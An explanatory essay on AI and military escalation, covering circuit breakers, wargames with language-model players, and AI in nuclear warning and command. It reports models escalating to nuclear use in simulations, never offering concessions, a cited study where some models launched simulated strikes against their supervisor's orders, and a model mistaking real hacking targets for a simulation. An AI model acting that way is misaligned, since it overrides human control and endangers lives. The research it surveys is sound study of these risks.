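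American share markets now have several automatic pauses, known as circuit breakers. The exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, and again if it falls 13 per cent, according to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a US government guide. They skip these two halts in the last 35 minutes of the day. A fall of 20 per cent at any time ends trading for the day. Each share also has a permitted price range based on its average price over the previous five minutes. If its price stays at the edge of that range for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes.

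A trading firm can accept trading halts because they stop its competitors too, and all the firms accept the same index as the measure of a crash. After the flash crash, the exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades, but a missile strike cannot be undone. No authority stands above both sides in a war, so a commander can order only his own weapons to stop.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* proposes that treaties require circuit breakers in all military AI. Software would calculate an "escalation metric" from factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and weapon types. If the metric rose too fast, both sides' systems would pause or scale back their attacks, while sensors kept working so commanders could see what was happening.

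The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law acknowledges that an aggressor might achieve its aims while staying below the threshold. It suggests refining the metric and argues that losing a skirmish may be better than starting a large war, though a state under attack might well disagree. Each side would also have to trust that the other had not removed the circuit breaker from its software, because this would be as hard to check as any other limit on military AI.

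States could still install their own circuit breakers. For example, a patrol boat could need a person's permission to fire more than two shots. In the flash crash, many firms' trading systems shut down at once, which did harm because it left too few buyers. But in a border incident, weapons that stop firing when something unexpected happens will usually calm matters. A state with such weapons takes a risk if the enemy keeps shooting, but it doesn't need a treaty to install the circuit breakers.

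### When speed makes escalation worse

In an invented example, two states have automated systems that answer every attack, and their leaders need 30 minutes to understand the situation and intervene. The table shows when speed matters by comparing the size of the latest attack after 30 minutes with the size of the first.

| Size of each reply | A reply every 10 minutes | A reply every minute |
|---|---|---|
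| 1.2 times the last attack | 1.7 times the first attack | about 237 times |
| 0.8 times the last attack | about half | about 0.1 per cent |

AI could make a war escalate by speeding up replies to attacks. Suppose each reply is 1.2 times as large as the attack before it, and leaders step in after 30 minutes. With a reply every 10 minutes, there are three replies in that time, and the last is about 1.7 times as large as the first attack. With a reply every minute, there are 30, and the last is about 237 times as large as the first attack. But if each reply is smaller than the attack before it, faster replies would end the exchange sooner.

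Attacks can escalate even if neither side wants a bigger war. If each side tries to match the last attack but overestimates its size by 20 per cent, every reply will be 1.2 times as large as the attack before it. A state can reduce this danger by programming its systems to reply with less force than the enemy appears to have used, though its generals may fear that this looks weak. Earlier intervention by leaders would also help. If the systems replied every minute, leaders would have to intervene within three minutes to limit the replies to about 1.7 times the size of the first attack.

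### How fast a war can really go

Physical weapons could not escalate as fast as the worst case in the table. If the first attack used 10 missiles, the thirtieth reply would need about 2,370, all launched within a minute. Scharre points out that missiles might take 20 minutes to arrive, so an exchange would probably last several hours. A ground invasion would take days at least. Leaders would therefore have some time to intervene, though their own bases might be under attack at the time.

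He expects something close to hyperwar in perhaps 30 or 40 years, except in cyberspace, where copies of a program cost almost nothing and travel instantly. Russian cyberattacks have already disabled some Ukrainian systems within seconds. Hyperwar may come sooner than he estimates in other kinds of war too, since he said in the same interview that AI advances he had once expected around 2040 were already happening.

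Scharre thinks the main obstacle to machine-speed warfare is how slowly armed forces adopt technology. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) adds that well-publicised failures of early systems can slow adoption further. But the Pentagon's recent push for faster adoption could bring such warfare closer.

Lindsay is more sceptical, joking that war at machine speed is "just 10 years away, and it always will be". In his view, AI succeeds in business because institutions provide plentiful data, stable conditions and agreement about what the system should achieve. In war, the enemy keeps changing its behaviour, and a government's officials may disagree about their aims. He therefore expects AI to work better in logistics and administration than in combat. If AI did speed up a war, conditions would change faster,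 and the system's training data would go out of date sooner.

Lindsay draws on the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on President Reagan's planned missile-defence system. Parnas argued that nobody could write the system's software without knowing what weapons and decoys the enemy would use. Programmers normally fix military software after it fails in the field, but this system would have had to work the first time, in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

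The American campaign in Iran suggests that AI can already speed up a war, but officers still had to approve Maven's recommendations. That fits Lindsay's expectation that people and software will work together. His argument is less reassuring about a flash war. Work asked about machines that decide badly, and Lindsay gives reasons to think that automated forces would perform badly, but not that states would refrain from using them.

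### Can better information calm a crisis?

Horowitz sets out both sides of the debate in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* and finds too little evidence to settle it. He writes mainly about nuclear weapons, but some of his points apply to any crisis. For example, leaders want to keep control over escalation, so they have reason not to hand decisions to software they don't trust.

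AI may also give leaders more time. If a missile will take 20 minutes to arrive and software cuts the time needed to identify it from five minutes to one, they have 19 minutes to consider a response instead of 15. They could use the extra minutes to check for a false alarm, or they could strike back sooner.

Scharre adds that better surveillance makes surprise attacks harder. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States used satellite pictures and other intelligence to warn its allies, which helped them prepare but did not prevent the invasion. Good information can calm a government that fears an attack, but it will not necessarily stop a government that has decided to attack.

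AI could make it harder for rivals to judge each other's strength. A state can count an enemy's tanks and aircraft, but Scharre doubts that it could tell, without fighting, whose drone-control software was better. Both sides might then expect to win and have little reason to back down.

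## What do wargames and experiments show about AI and escalation?

Two largely autonomous forces have not yet fought a war, so most of the evidence on AI and escalation comes from wargames. The players act as governments or commanders in an invented crisis and respond as it unfolds. The players were once all people, but researchers now also give these roles to language models.

### Games with human players

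*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame set in a future where China dominates its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance its power, and all of them have autonomous weapons. Players chose how much autonomy to give their weapons and used that choice to show resolve. The machines' speed then caused escalation that the players had not intended. Yuna Wong, who led the study, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team had wondered whether robots might just destroy one another without anyone caring, but the simulated fighting killed people and, she said, "it was a different game after that".

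RAND's evidence is weak. The autonomous weapons in its game were imaginary, so their behaviour depended on what the staff and players assumed. A single game also can't show whether the same crisis would have escalated less with ordinary weapons.

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg did make a comparison of this kind, although his drones were remotely piloted rather than autonomous. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), he randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team played US military planners and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after the fictional state of Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three learned that its crew of four had died.

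None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, but all three crewed-aircraft teams did. The drone teams preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force near the disputed area. Seven teams is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be chance. If three of the teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft Katunia shot down, random assignment had only a 1 in 35 chance of putting exactly those three in the crewed group. A survey experiment with military officers supported the finding.

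The crew always died, so the game can't separate the effect of having a crew from the effect of their deaths. No opponent responded to the teams' plans, and politicians may weigh public anger differently than military planners do.

Some real incidents fit the pattern. When Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

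In June 2019, Iran shot down an American drone, a Navy Global Hawk worth about $130 million. "We had nobody in the drone," President Trump said, adding that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". The United States responded with a cyberattack. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) likewise concludes that the incident did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. But it came closer to escalation than Lin-Greenberg's games would suggest. Trump had to cancel a strike on Iran, whereas none of the drone teams in the games recommended a strike.

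The loss of a crew does not always lead to an attack either. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed 31 people. The United States mobilised large forces but did not strike.

Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, argues that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. Drones could still make serious clashes more common. If a state replaced 10 crewed missions, each with a 10 per cent chance of leading to a serious clash, with 50 drone missions that each had a 3 per cent chance, the expected number of serious clashes would rise from 1 to 1.5. Lin-Greenberg accepts that a state may lose patience if its rival keeps shooting down its drones.

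These results are about losing a machine, and they offer little comfort if a machine kills a rival's sailors by mistake.

### Early games with language models

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published one of the first studies of language models in a wargame. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes and reuses its design. Eight copies of a model each led a country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Rivera's team tested five models and ran each simulation ten times. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly. GPT-4-Base, the only one not further trained to give answers people prefer, escalated most. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that peaceful actions were more common than escalation,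 and that violent or nuclear actions were rare.

The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with teams of national-security experts in a fictional US-China crisis near the Taiwan Strait. The game had no nuclear options. Many of the models' answers resembled the experts', but the models could be more aggressive, and their answers changed with the details of the scenario, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

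### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a longer and more elaborate game with newer models. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

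On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match. They had 30 options, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. The program revealed both actions at once and shifted territory to the side that had escalated more. A model with a large enough lead in territory won outright.

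The program also simulated accidents. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. Only the side that took the action knew that the escalation was accidental.

Payne reports nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns. The figure may be slightly too high, because Payne counts every option from a limited nuclear strike upwards, and two of the higher options are only threats to attack cities. The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation. Each model appears 14 times, since a game against itself counts twice.

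| Model | Limited nuclear strike or above | Threat to attack cities or above | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of accidents. In one of those two games, GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident turned them into an attack on the enemy's cities.

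Payne counted 268 nuclear moves where he could observe the next move, and the opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of them.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest action that any model took was "Return to Start Line", which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Payne classes this as keeping the status quo, but it meant sending all forces back to where they were before the crisis, which many people would call de-escalation.

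GPT-5.2 escalated much more when it faced a deadline. Without one, it reached the level of nuclear strikes in 17 per cent of its appearances and lost every game against another model. With one, it reached that level every time and won 75 per cent of its games. A safety test that used only open-ended crises would have made it look much more restrained than it was in the games with deadlines. Payne cautions that those games also had different storylines, so he can't be sure that the deadline caused the change.

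The rules and briefings probably explain much of the escalation. Territory went to whichever side escalated more, so a model that made concessions would usually lose ground. The models did not see a number for each option, but they could see territory change hands. Nuclear fighting reduced both sides' forces, but a side could still win afterwards, and the scoring did not count dead civilians. The briefings also encouraged the models to use force. According to one, success "requires decisive nuclear action", and according to another, a leader facing the destruction of the regime must consider "all options".

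Still, the models responded differently to the same situation. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities, while GPT-5.2, playing against itself, never went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. But Payne's 21 games are too few to measure such differences reliably, and newer versions have since replaced all three models.

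### A benchmark of 380,000 answers

Jensen and his colleagues at CSIS and the American company Scale AI asked models for single decisions instead of having them play a game. Two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The others covered arms control, other countries' nuclear programmes and whether to build nuclear weapons. For each crisis, a model had to recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. They asked each of eight models all 9,514 resulting questions five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

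When asked about escalation, each model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, from 8 to 22 per cent of the time depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues worry that such advice could make nuclear threats seem more normal.

The models were also inconsistent. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers matched only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear one in another. Staff officers who separately put the same question to the same model could therefore bring their commander very different advice.

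The models' recommendations also varied by country. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and in about 10 per cent when they advised the United States. This difference may reflect real states' nuclear policies rather than bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. It raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

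Without human answers to the same questions, the benchmark can't show whether the models are more aggressive than experts. The fixed list of answers may also have distorted the results. When the researchers repeated a few escalation questions with a "None of the above" option, the models chose it 12 times out of 64. They often suggested combining options or attaching conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

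### Can better instructions reduce escalation?

Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter tested whether ordinary users could make a model less aggressive without retraining it. They reused Rivera's game, with a small model, Mistral-7B, playing all eight countries, and ran it ten times at each setting. The game gave each action a score, from −2 for a peace initiative to 60 for a nuclear attack.

One change adjusted the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. The others added fewer than 50 words to the instructions.

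| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature of 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature of 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to balance goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

A short summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8 per cent. Nuclear attacks, which were already rare, disappeared with the instruction to consider de-escalation. The countries still became more hostile over the 14 days, but less so than without the instruction.

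These effects are large for so little work, and an armed force that uses language models would be foolish to ignore them. But Elbaum and Panter go too far in concluding that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. They tested one small model in one opening situation and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A low temperature makes a model more predictable, which helps only if its most likely answer is restrained. Someone could also probably replace the 50 words that reduced escalation with others that increase it.

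Users may also change a model's advice unintentionally through their choice of language. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test of nine models in which two invented countries compete for a resource called "oranium". Only one country has nuclear weapons, and launching them eliminates the other country and ends the game. Every model received the same history and made one decision, in round 10, so only the language differed. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

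### Why the results conflict

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describe games in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list. They staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when that side was given an explicit goal, to settle the dispute on its own terms.

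| Study | Type of decision | Available actions | Goal or scoring | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Up to 40 linked turns | List of 30 | Escalating more than the rival gains territory | 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Single answers | List of 5 | None | Under 2% of answers |
| Elbaum and Panter | 14 linked days | List of 27 | Each country has its own aims | Rare, and none with the de-escalation instruction |
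| League and Dawson | Several linked turns | Any | Players set their own goals | None |
| League and Dawson, final version | Several linked turns | Any | One side must settle the dispute on its terms | Yes |

Part of the gap between the first two rows comes from what the researchers counted. Payne counted games, which averaged about 16 turns with two decisions in each. If every decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of such games would include at least one. So a model that almost never recommends a nuclear strike can still be dangerous if it makes many decisions.

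Differences between models can't fully explain the other half of the gap between the two studies, because GPT-5.2 took part in both. Payne's models also faced an opponent that kept escalating, and his rules rewarded them for escalating further.

Other researchers blame the training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that models learn from a literature full of threats and deterrence, with much less about de-escalation. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, who worked on both of the 2024 studies, said it was "almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation", The Decoder reports. This is plausible and might explain why Payne's models never made concessions. But behaviour changed between League and Dawson's second and third games even though the training data stayed the same.

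League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge they can't say which difference from Payne's game mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying whether the players choose actions from a list and whether they receive a goal. This cheap experiment would help show whether the earlier results came from the models or from the rules of the games. Goals also matter outside games, since a real government would probably give a model one.

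Some simulations with explicit choices end without catastrophe. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes AI simulations in which nuclear use was usually limited and aimed at military operations. The most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining.

### What a game can show about a real crisis

Neither language models nor human players face real stakes in a wargame, and Lin-Greenberg notes that this may lead people to take more risks than they would in life. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) recounts how Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame played by people, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The game shocked its participants and contributed to a change in US policy. Because human players have also escalated to nuclear war, a simulated nuclear war doesn't prove that AI is unusually aggressive. People can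 still learn useful lessons from games that don't predict what leaders would do.

Models may also treat the task as fiction. In the study of prompt languages, several of the nine models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all of them took part when the researchers presented the question as a move in an academic game. A model that plays a ruthless leader in a game might refuse to advise a real one. A model advising a government could also mistake a real crisis for a simulation. In the British hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 often concluded that real targets were part of a simulation.

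Some models may repeat history. In League and Dawson's games about the Napoleonic Wars, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier. A model trained on a great deal of writing about the Cold War might likewise copy the arguments of Cold War strategists, whether or not they fit the crisis at hand. Running the same model a thousand times would not reveal this tendency, because every run would share it.

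No state is known to have given a language model the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and Payne writes that nobody proposes it. This limits what we can conclude from the most alarming results. For example, Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study of 12 models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Such disobedience would be disastrous in a system that controlled real weapons, but a model that can only write advice cannot launch a strike.

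The more realistic danger is that a model's advice influences a person. A tired official who asks for five options may find a nuclear threat among them and start to see it as an ordinary choice, or may reject it and trust the model less. The games with AI players cannot show which is more likely, because no person in them had to decide what to do with the models' recommendations.

Researchers already have most of what they need to test how AI advice affects escalation. *Algorithmic Stability* describes games that CSIS ran in 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. CSIS randomly varied what the players knew about a rival's use of AI. A similar experiment could give some teams a model's advice, others the same advice under a human analyst's name, and the rest no advice. If the teams with advice recommended nuclear threats more often, comparing the three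 groups could show how much of the effect came from the content of the advice and how much from the players' trust in AI.

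## What are the dangers of using AI in nuclear warning and command?

Computers have helped run nuclear forces since the 1960s. Agahi explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) that American early-warning systems already detect and track possible missile launches semi-automatically. The United States is now modernising the sensors, command posts and communications links it would use to detect a nuclear attack and order a response, so it has to decide how much of this work to give to AI.

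The Pentagon does not seem to be in a hurry to adopt AI for nuclear uses. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, June 2026) said these uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Its one example of progress on nuclear uses was using AI to protect nuclear command networks from hackers.

### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when an authorised leader orders their use, because a rival who doubted this might take more risks. They must also never go off by accident or without authorisation. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that safeguards against an unauthorised launch can also block an authorised one, a problem known as the always/never dilemma.

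Suppose an officer carries out 99 per cent of genuine launch orders but also acts on 1 per cent of false ones. If two officers like this must both turn a key, and they judge independently, they will act on only 0.01 per cent of false orders but fail to carry out about 2 per cent of genuine ones. If either officer can launch alone, they will almost never fail to carry out a genuine order, but they will act on about 2 per cent of false ones. Changing the number of keys therefore reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Better information could reduce both, which is the main attraction of AI.

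AI might also save time. American and Russian forces should be able to retaliate after a first strike, but they could lose many of the missiles they keep in silos. Leaders who receive a warning therefore have a reason to "launch on warning", before the enemy's missiles land. They have only minutes to decide, so saving even a little time would help.

### What Petrov knew

One night in September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when a computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. It then reported four more. Petrov could not launch anything himself, but his superiors would rely on his report. He told them that the system was malfunctioning. He was right. The Soviet satellites had registered sunlight glinting off clouds as missile launches.

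Petrov had reasons to doubt the alarm that were not in the satellite data. The system was new, and he knew that such technology often failed. He expected a country starting a nuclear war to launch far more than five missiles. He called the ground radar operators, who saw nothing. He also understood how many people would die if he got it wrong.

Engineers could automate some of this by programming a system to report an attack only when satellites and radars agree. A modern language model could probably identify five missiles as too few. Scharre accepts that AI might have judged the situation as well as Petrov did, but doubts it would do so reliably. Writing software that checks whether its own sensors can be trusted is also harder.

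The case is not strong evidence that people are reliable either. Petrov later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even, and another officer might have reported an attack. Knowing that the system was new also helped him. He would have had less reason to doubt it if it had worked perfectly for 20 years.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz warns that a force that trusts its warning software completely might remove its watch officers, or that automation bias might stop the officers it keeps from questioning the software. He suggests that a little too much distrust of a good system could be useful.

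### How VRYAN collected bad data

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union also had a secret computer system called VRYAN, meant to estimate the likelihood of a surprise American attack. KGB agents collected possible signs of preparation, such as how much blood the United States was stockpiling and where its political and military leaders were. Their superiors judged them on how much information they brought in, so the agents had a reason to file reports even when they had found nothing. Scharre says the resulting data was bogus.

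A better algorithm would not have solved this problem. A modern version could use satellite pictures and intercepted messages, which an agent can't easily invent, but its developers would still have to decide which events were signs of an attack.

Many of those events are also signs of fear. Suppose one state's software warns of an attack, so the state moves its missile launchers out of their bases to protect them. Its rival's software counts the movement as preparation for an attack and raises its estimate of the risk, so the rival moves its launchers too. The first state's software then counts that movement as further evidence of an attack, although neither government planned one. As with the trading programs in the flash crash, neither state could discover this feedback by testing only its own software.

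### No surprise attacks to learn from

No country has ever launched a surprise nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed rival, so developers can't check a system that predicts or recognises one against real attacks, as they can check an image classifier against what was really in the pictures. They would have to train the system on simulated attacks, as Horowitz points out, and a real enemy would try to do something the simulations had left out.

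Operators can learn something about a warning system's false alarms from experience, but it takes a long time. If a system ran for 40 years without a false alarm, statisticians could say with 95 per cent confidence only that it would average fewer than about one every 13 years. They still could not tell from those 40 years how often it would miss a real attack.

Even a very good warning system would give mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack is 1 in 1,000 each year and the system is certain to detect it. With one false alarm a decade, only about 1 alarm in 100 would be real. Cutting false alarms to one a century would raise this to 1 in 11. These results depend heavily on the chance of an attack, which nobody can measure and which would rise during a crisis.

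Scharre imagines a system that reports a 70 per cent probability of an attack. An officer would have no past cases to show whether attacks follow 70 per cent of such warnings. The officer could ask the system for its reasons, but the explanation might not match how the network reached the number. Scharre therefore thinks using AI to predict attacks is unwise, though he expects armed forces and intelligence agencies to move cautiously in that direction.

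### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders. Horowitz writes that, in most accounts, Perimeter would contact the Soviet General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack. If nobody answered, it would give local commanders the authority to launch and fire rockets that transmitted the order to attack the United States.

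Researchers disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) treats it as a deployed system that handed launch authority to the lower-level official operating it. If that official could refuse to launch, Perimeter was less automatic than its nickname, "Dead Hand", suggests. But an official who had lost contact with Moscow and had a report of nuclear explosions would have had little basis for refusing.

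A reasonable argument for a dead hand is that leaders who are sure their forces will retaliate without them have less need to launch on warning, so they can wait to see whether an alarm is real. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs one to deter an attack on Washington. The danger is that a false detection could coincide with a breakdown in communications.

Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a state might also use automation for blackmail. A threat to start a nuclear war over a small country is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but it may be easier to believe if a computer will carry it out. They gave British members of parliament and the public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens Britain and other NATO countries with a nuclear attack if they help Estonia. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more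 willing to back down, when Russia had automated it.

This survey described an imaginary crisis, and real leaders would have advisers and allies to consult. Russia would also have to convince them that the automation was real, which would be difficult because outsiders can't see the launch software and Russia could be bluffing. The result is still worrying because it gives governments a reason to automate nuclear launch that is unrelated to safety.

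### Could AI make a first strike seem possible?

Nuclear-armed states protect some of their weapons by hiding them on submarines or on lorries that move around the country. AI could make both easier to find. Drones could watch roads for long periods while software combined their pictures with satellite data. Underwater sensors could listen for submarines in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. If an attacker could find all of a rival's weapons, it might hope to destroy them before the rival could use them.

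Scharre thinks such a strike is very unlikely to work, because the attacker would have to destroy nearly every weapon and shoot down any missiles launched by those that survived. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average, five would survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be only 0.6 per cent. Even with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, the chance that at least one survived would be 63 per cent, and one nuclear missile can destroy a city.

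An attacker would also have to track a launcher after finding it. If a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour will have moved about 13 kilometres. The attacker would have to track all the launchers at once and keep sending new positions to its weapons, while the defender used decoys and hid the launchers. Submarines are even harder to track. Horowitz notes that small underwater drones have limited power and that communicating underwater is difficult, so better AI alone would not make submarines easy to detect.

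The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press rate the danger higher. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they argued that more accurate weapons and better sensors were making nuclear forces much more vulnerable than most people assumed. Their argument is based on more than AI, and it is strongest for a small arsenal like North Korea's. Horowitz's view is closer to Scharre's, but he says the risk would grow if AI and related technologies such as batteries advanced faster than most experts expected.

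Scharre's main worry is that a defender may feel vulnerable to a first strike even if no attacker would dare to try one. The defender may then build more weapons, or feel pressure in a crisis to launch its weapons before it loses them. He believes American drones, satellites and other advances are part of the reason for China's nuclear build-up. Schwartz and Horowitz report that China is on course to go from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says China's motives remain uncertain, so nobody can say how much of this growth is a response to technology. American analysts now argue that the United States needs enough weapons to counter Russia and China together, which may prompt both countries to build more.

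The same fear could lead to riskier uses of AI. Horowitz expects that states confident in their ability to retaliate will keep AI out of launch decisions, because they have little to gain from it. A state that fears losing its weapons may accept a less reliable system if it is faster or harder to destroy. He names North Korea and Pakistan as countries that might be tempted, and links Russia's interest in nuclear-armed underwater drones to its weakness in conventional forces. If he is right, American success in tracking launchers could encourage the kind of automation that Americans fear. Scharre calls tracking mobile launchers a great potential use of image classifiers, which is hard to reconcile with his worry about how the launchers' owners would react.

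A fast conventional war could have a similar effect, because leaders who expect to lose within hours may give local commanders advance permission to launch nuclear weapons. Horowitz replies that nuclear war plans already allow for sudden defeat, but he admits that some countries use the same command networks for nuclear and conventional forces. An enemy that attacked such a network to win a conventional battle might appear to be preparing a nuclear strike.

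### A system that argues for a false alarm

AI could also make nuclear war less likely. Better surveillance would make surprise attacks harder to hide and give officers more ways to check a warning. If a state's communications become more reliable, its rivals have less reason to think they could prevent it from retaliating.

Scharre's most original suggestion is a system that only gives reasons to think an alarm is false. It would remind officers to check whether someone had loaded a training tape, whether a scientific rocket had just taken off, or whether a sensor was faulty. The first two have caused false alarms before. In 1979, training data made American screens show a large Soviet attack, and in 1995 a Norwegian research rocket alarmed Russian radar operators.

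The available data suits this task much better than it suits predicting attacks. Warning centres have records of many past false alarms, so developers could test whether the system would have suggested the right explanation for each. The system's obvious weakness is that it would also suggest false-alarm explanations during a real attack. Officers would have to treat its answers as a list of things to check, and check them quickly. In a real attack, a country could lose some of its missiles because of the delay, but acting on a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

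### Promises to keep people in control

The United States promised in its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar public statements. Some members of the U.S. Congress want to require human control by law.

On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that China had not said this before. According to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said nobody had feared that either country was about to hand control to AI.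 The statement probably changed little at the time, but it gave both governments a basis for further agreement.

The two leaders' wording is narrower than the American promise because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. A president who ordered a launch after reading only an AI system's mistaken assessment would still have made the decision. For this reason, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that a human in the loop is not enough. It recommends that every nuclear-armed state hold regular independent reviews of how its systems could fail, including intelligence and decision-support software outside the launch system.

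In December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded human "control and oversight" of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that all the nuclear-weapon states opposed the resolution or abstained. China must therefore have abstained.

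The three Western powers could have voted this way without abandoning their promises. The resolution covered whole command systems, and it described human control as a measure to keep until all nuclear weapons are eliminated, a goal that nuclear-armed states tend to resist in UN texts. The US delegation objected to another resolution on military AI because it might lead to a "global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, and it may have objected to this one for the same reason. Still, the votes suggest that these governments prefer to word their promises themselves.

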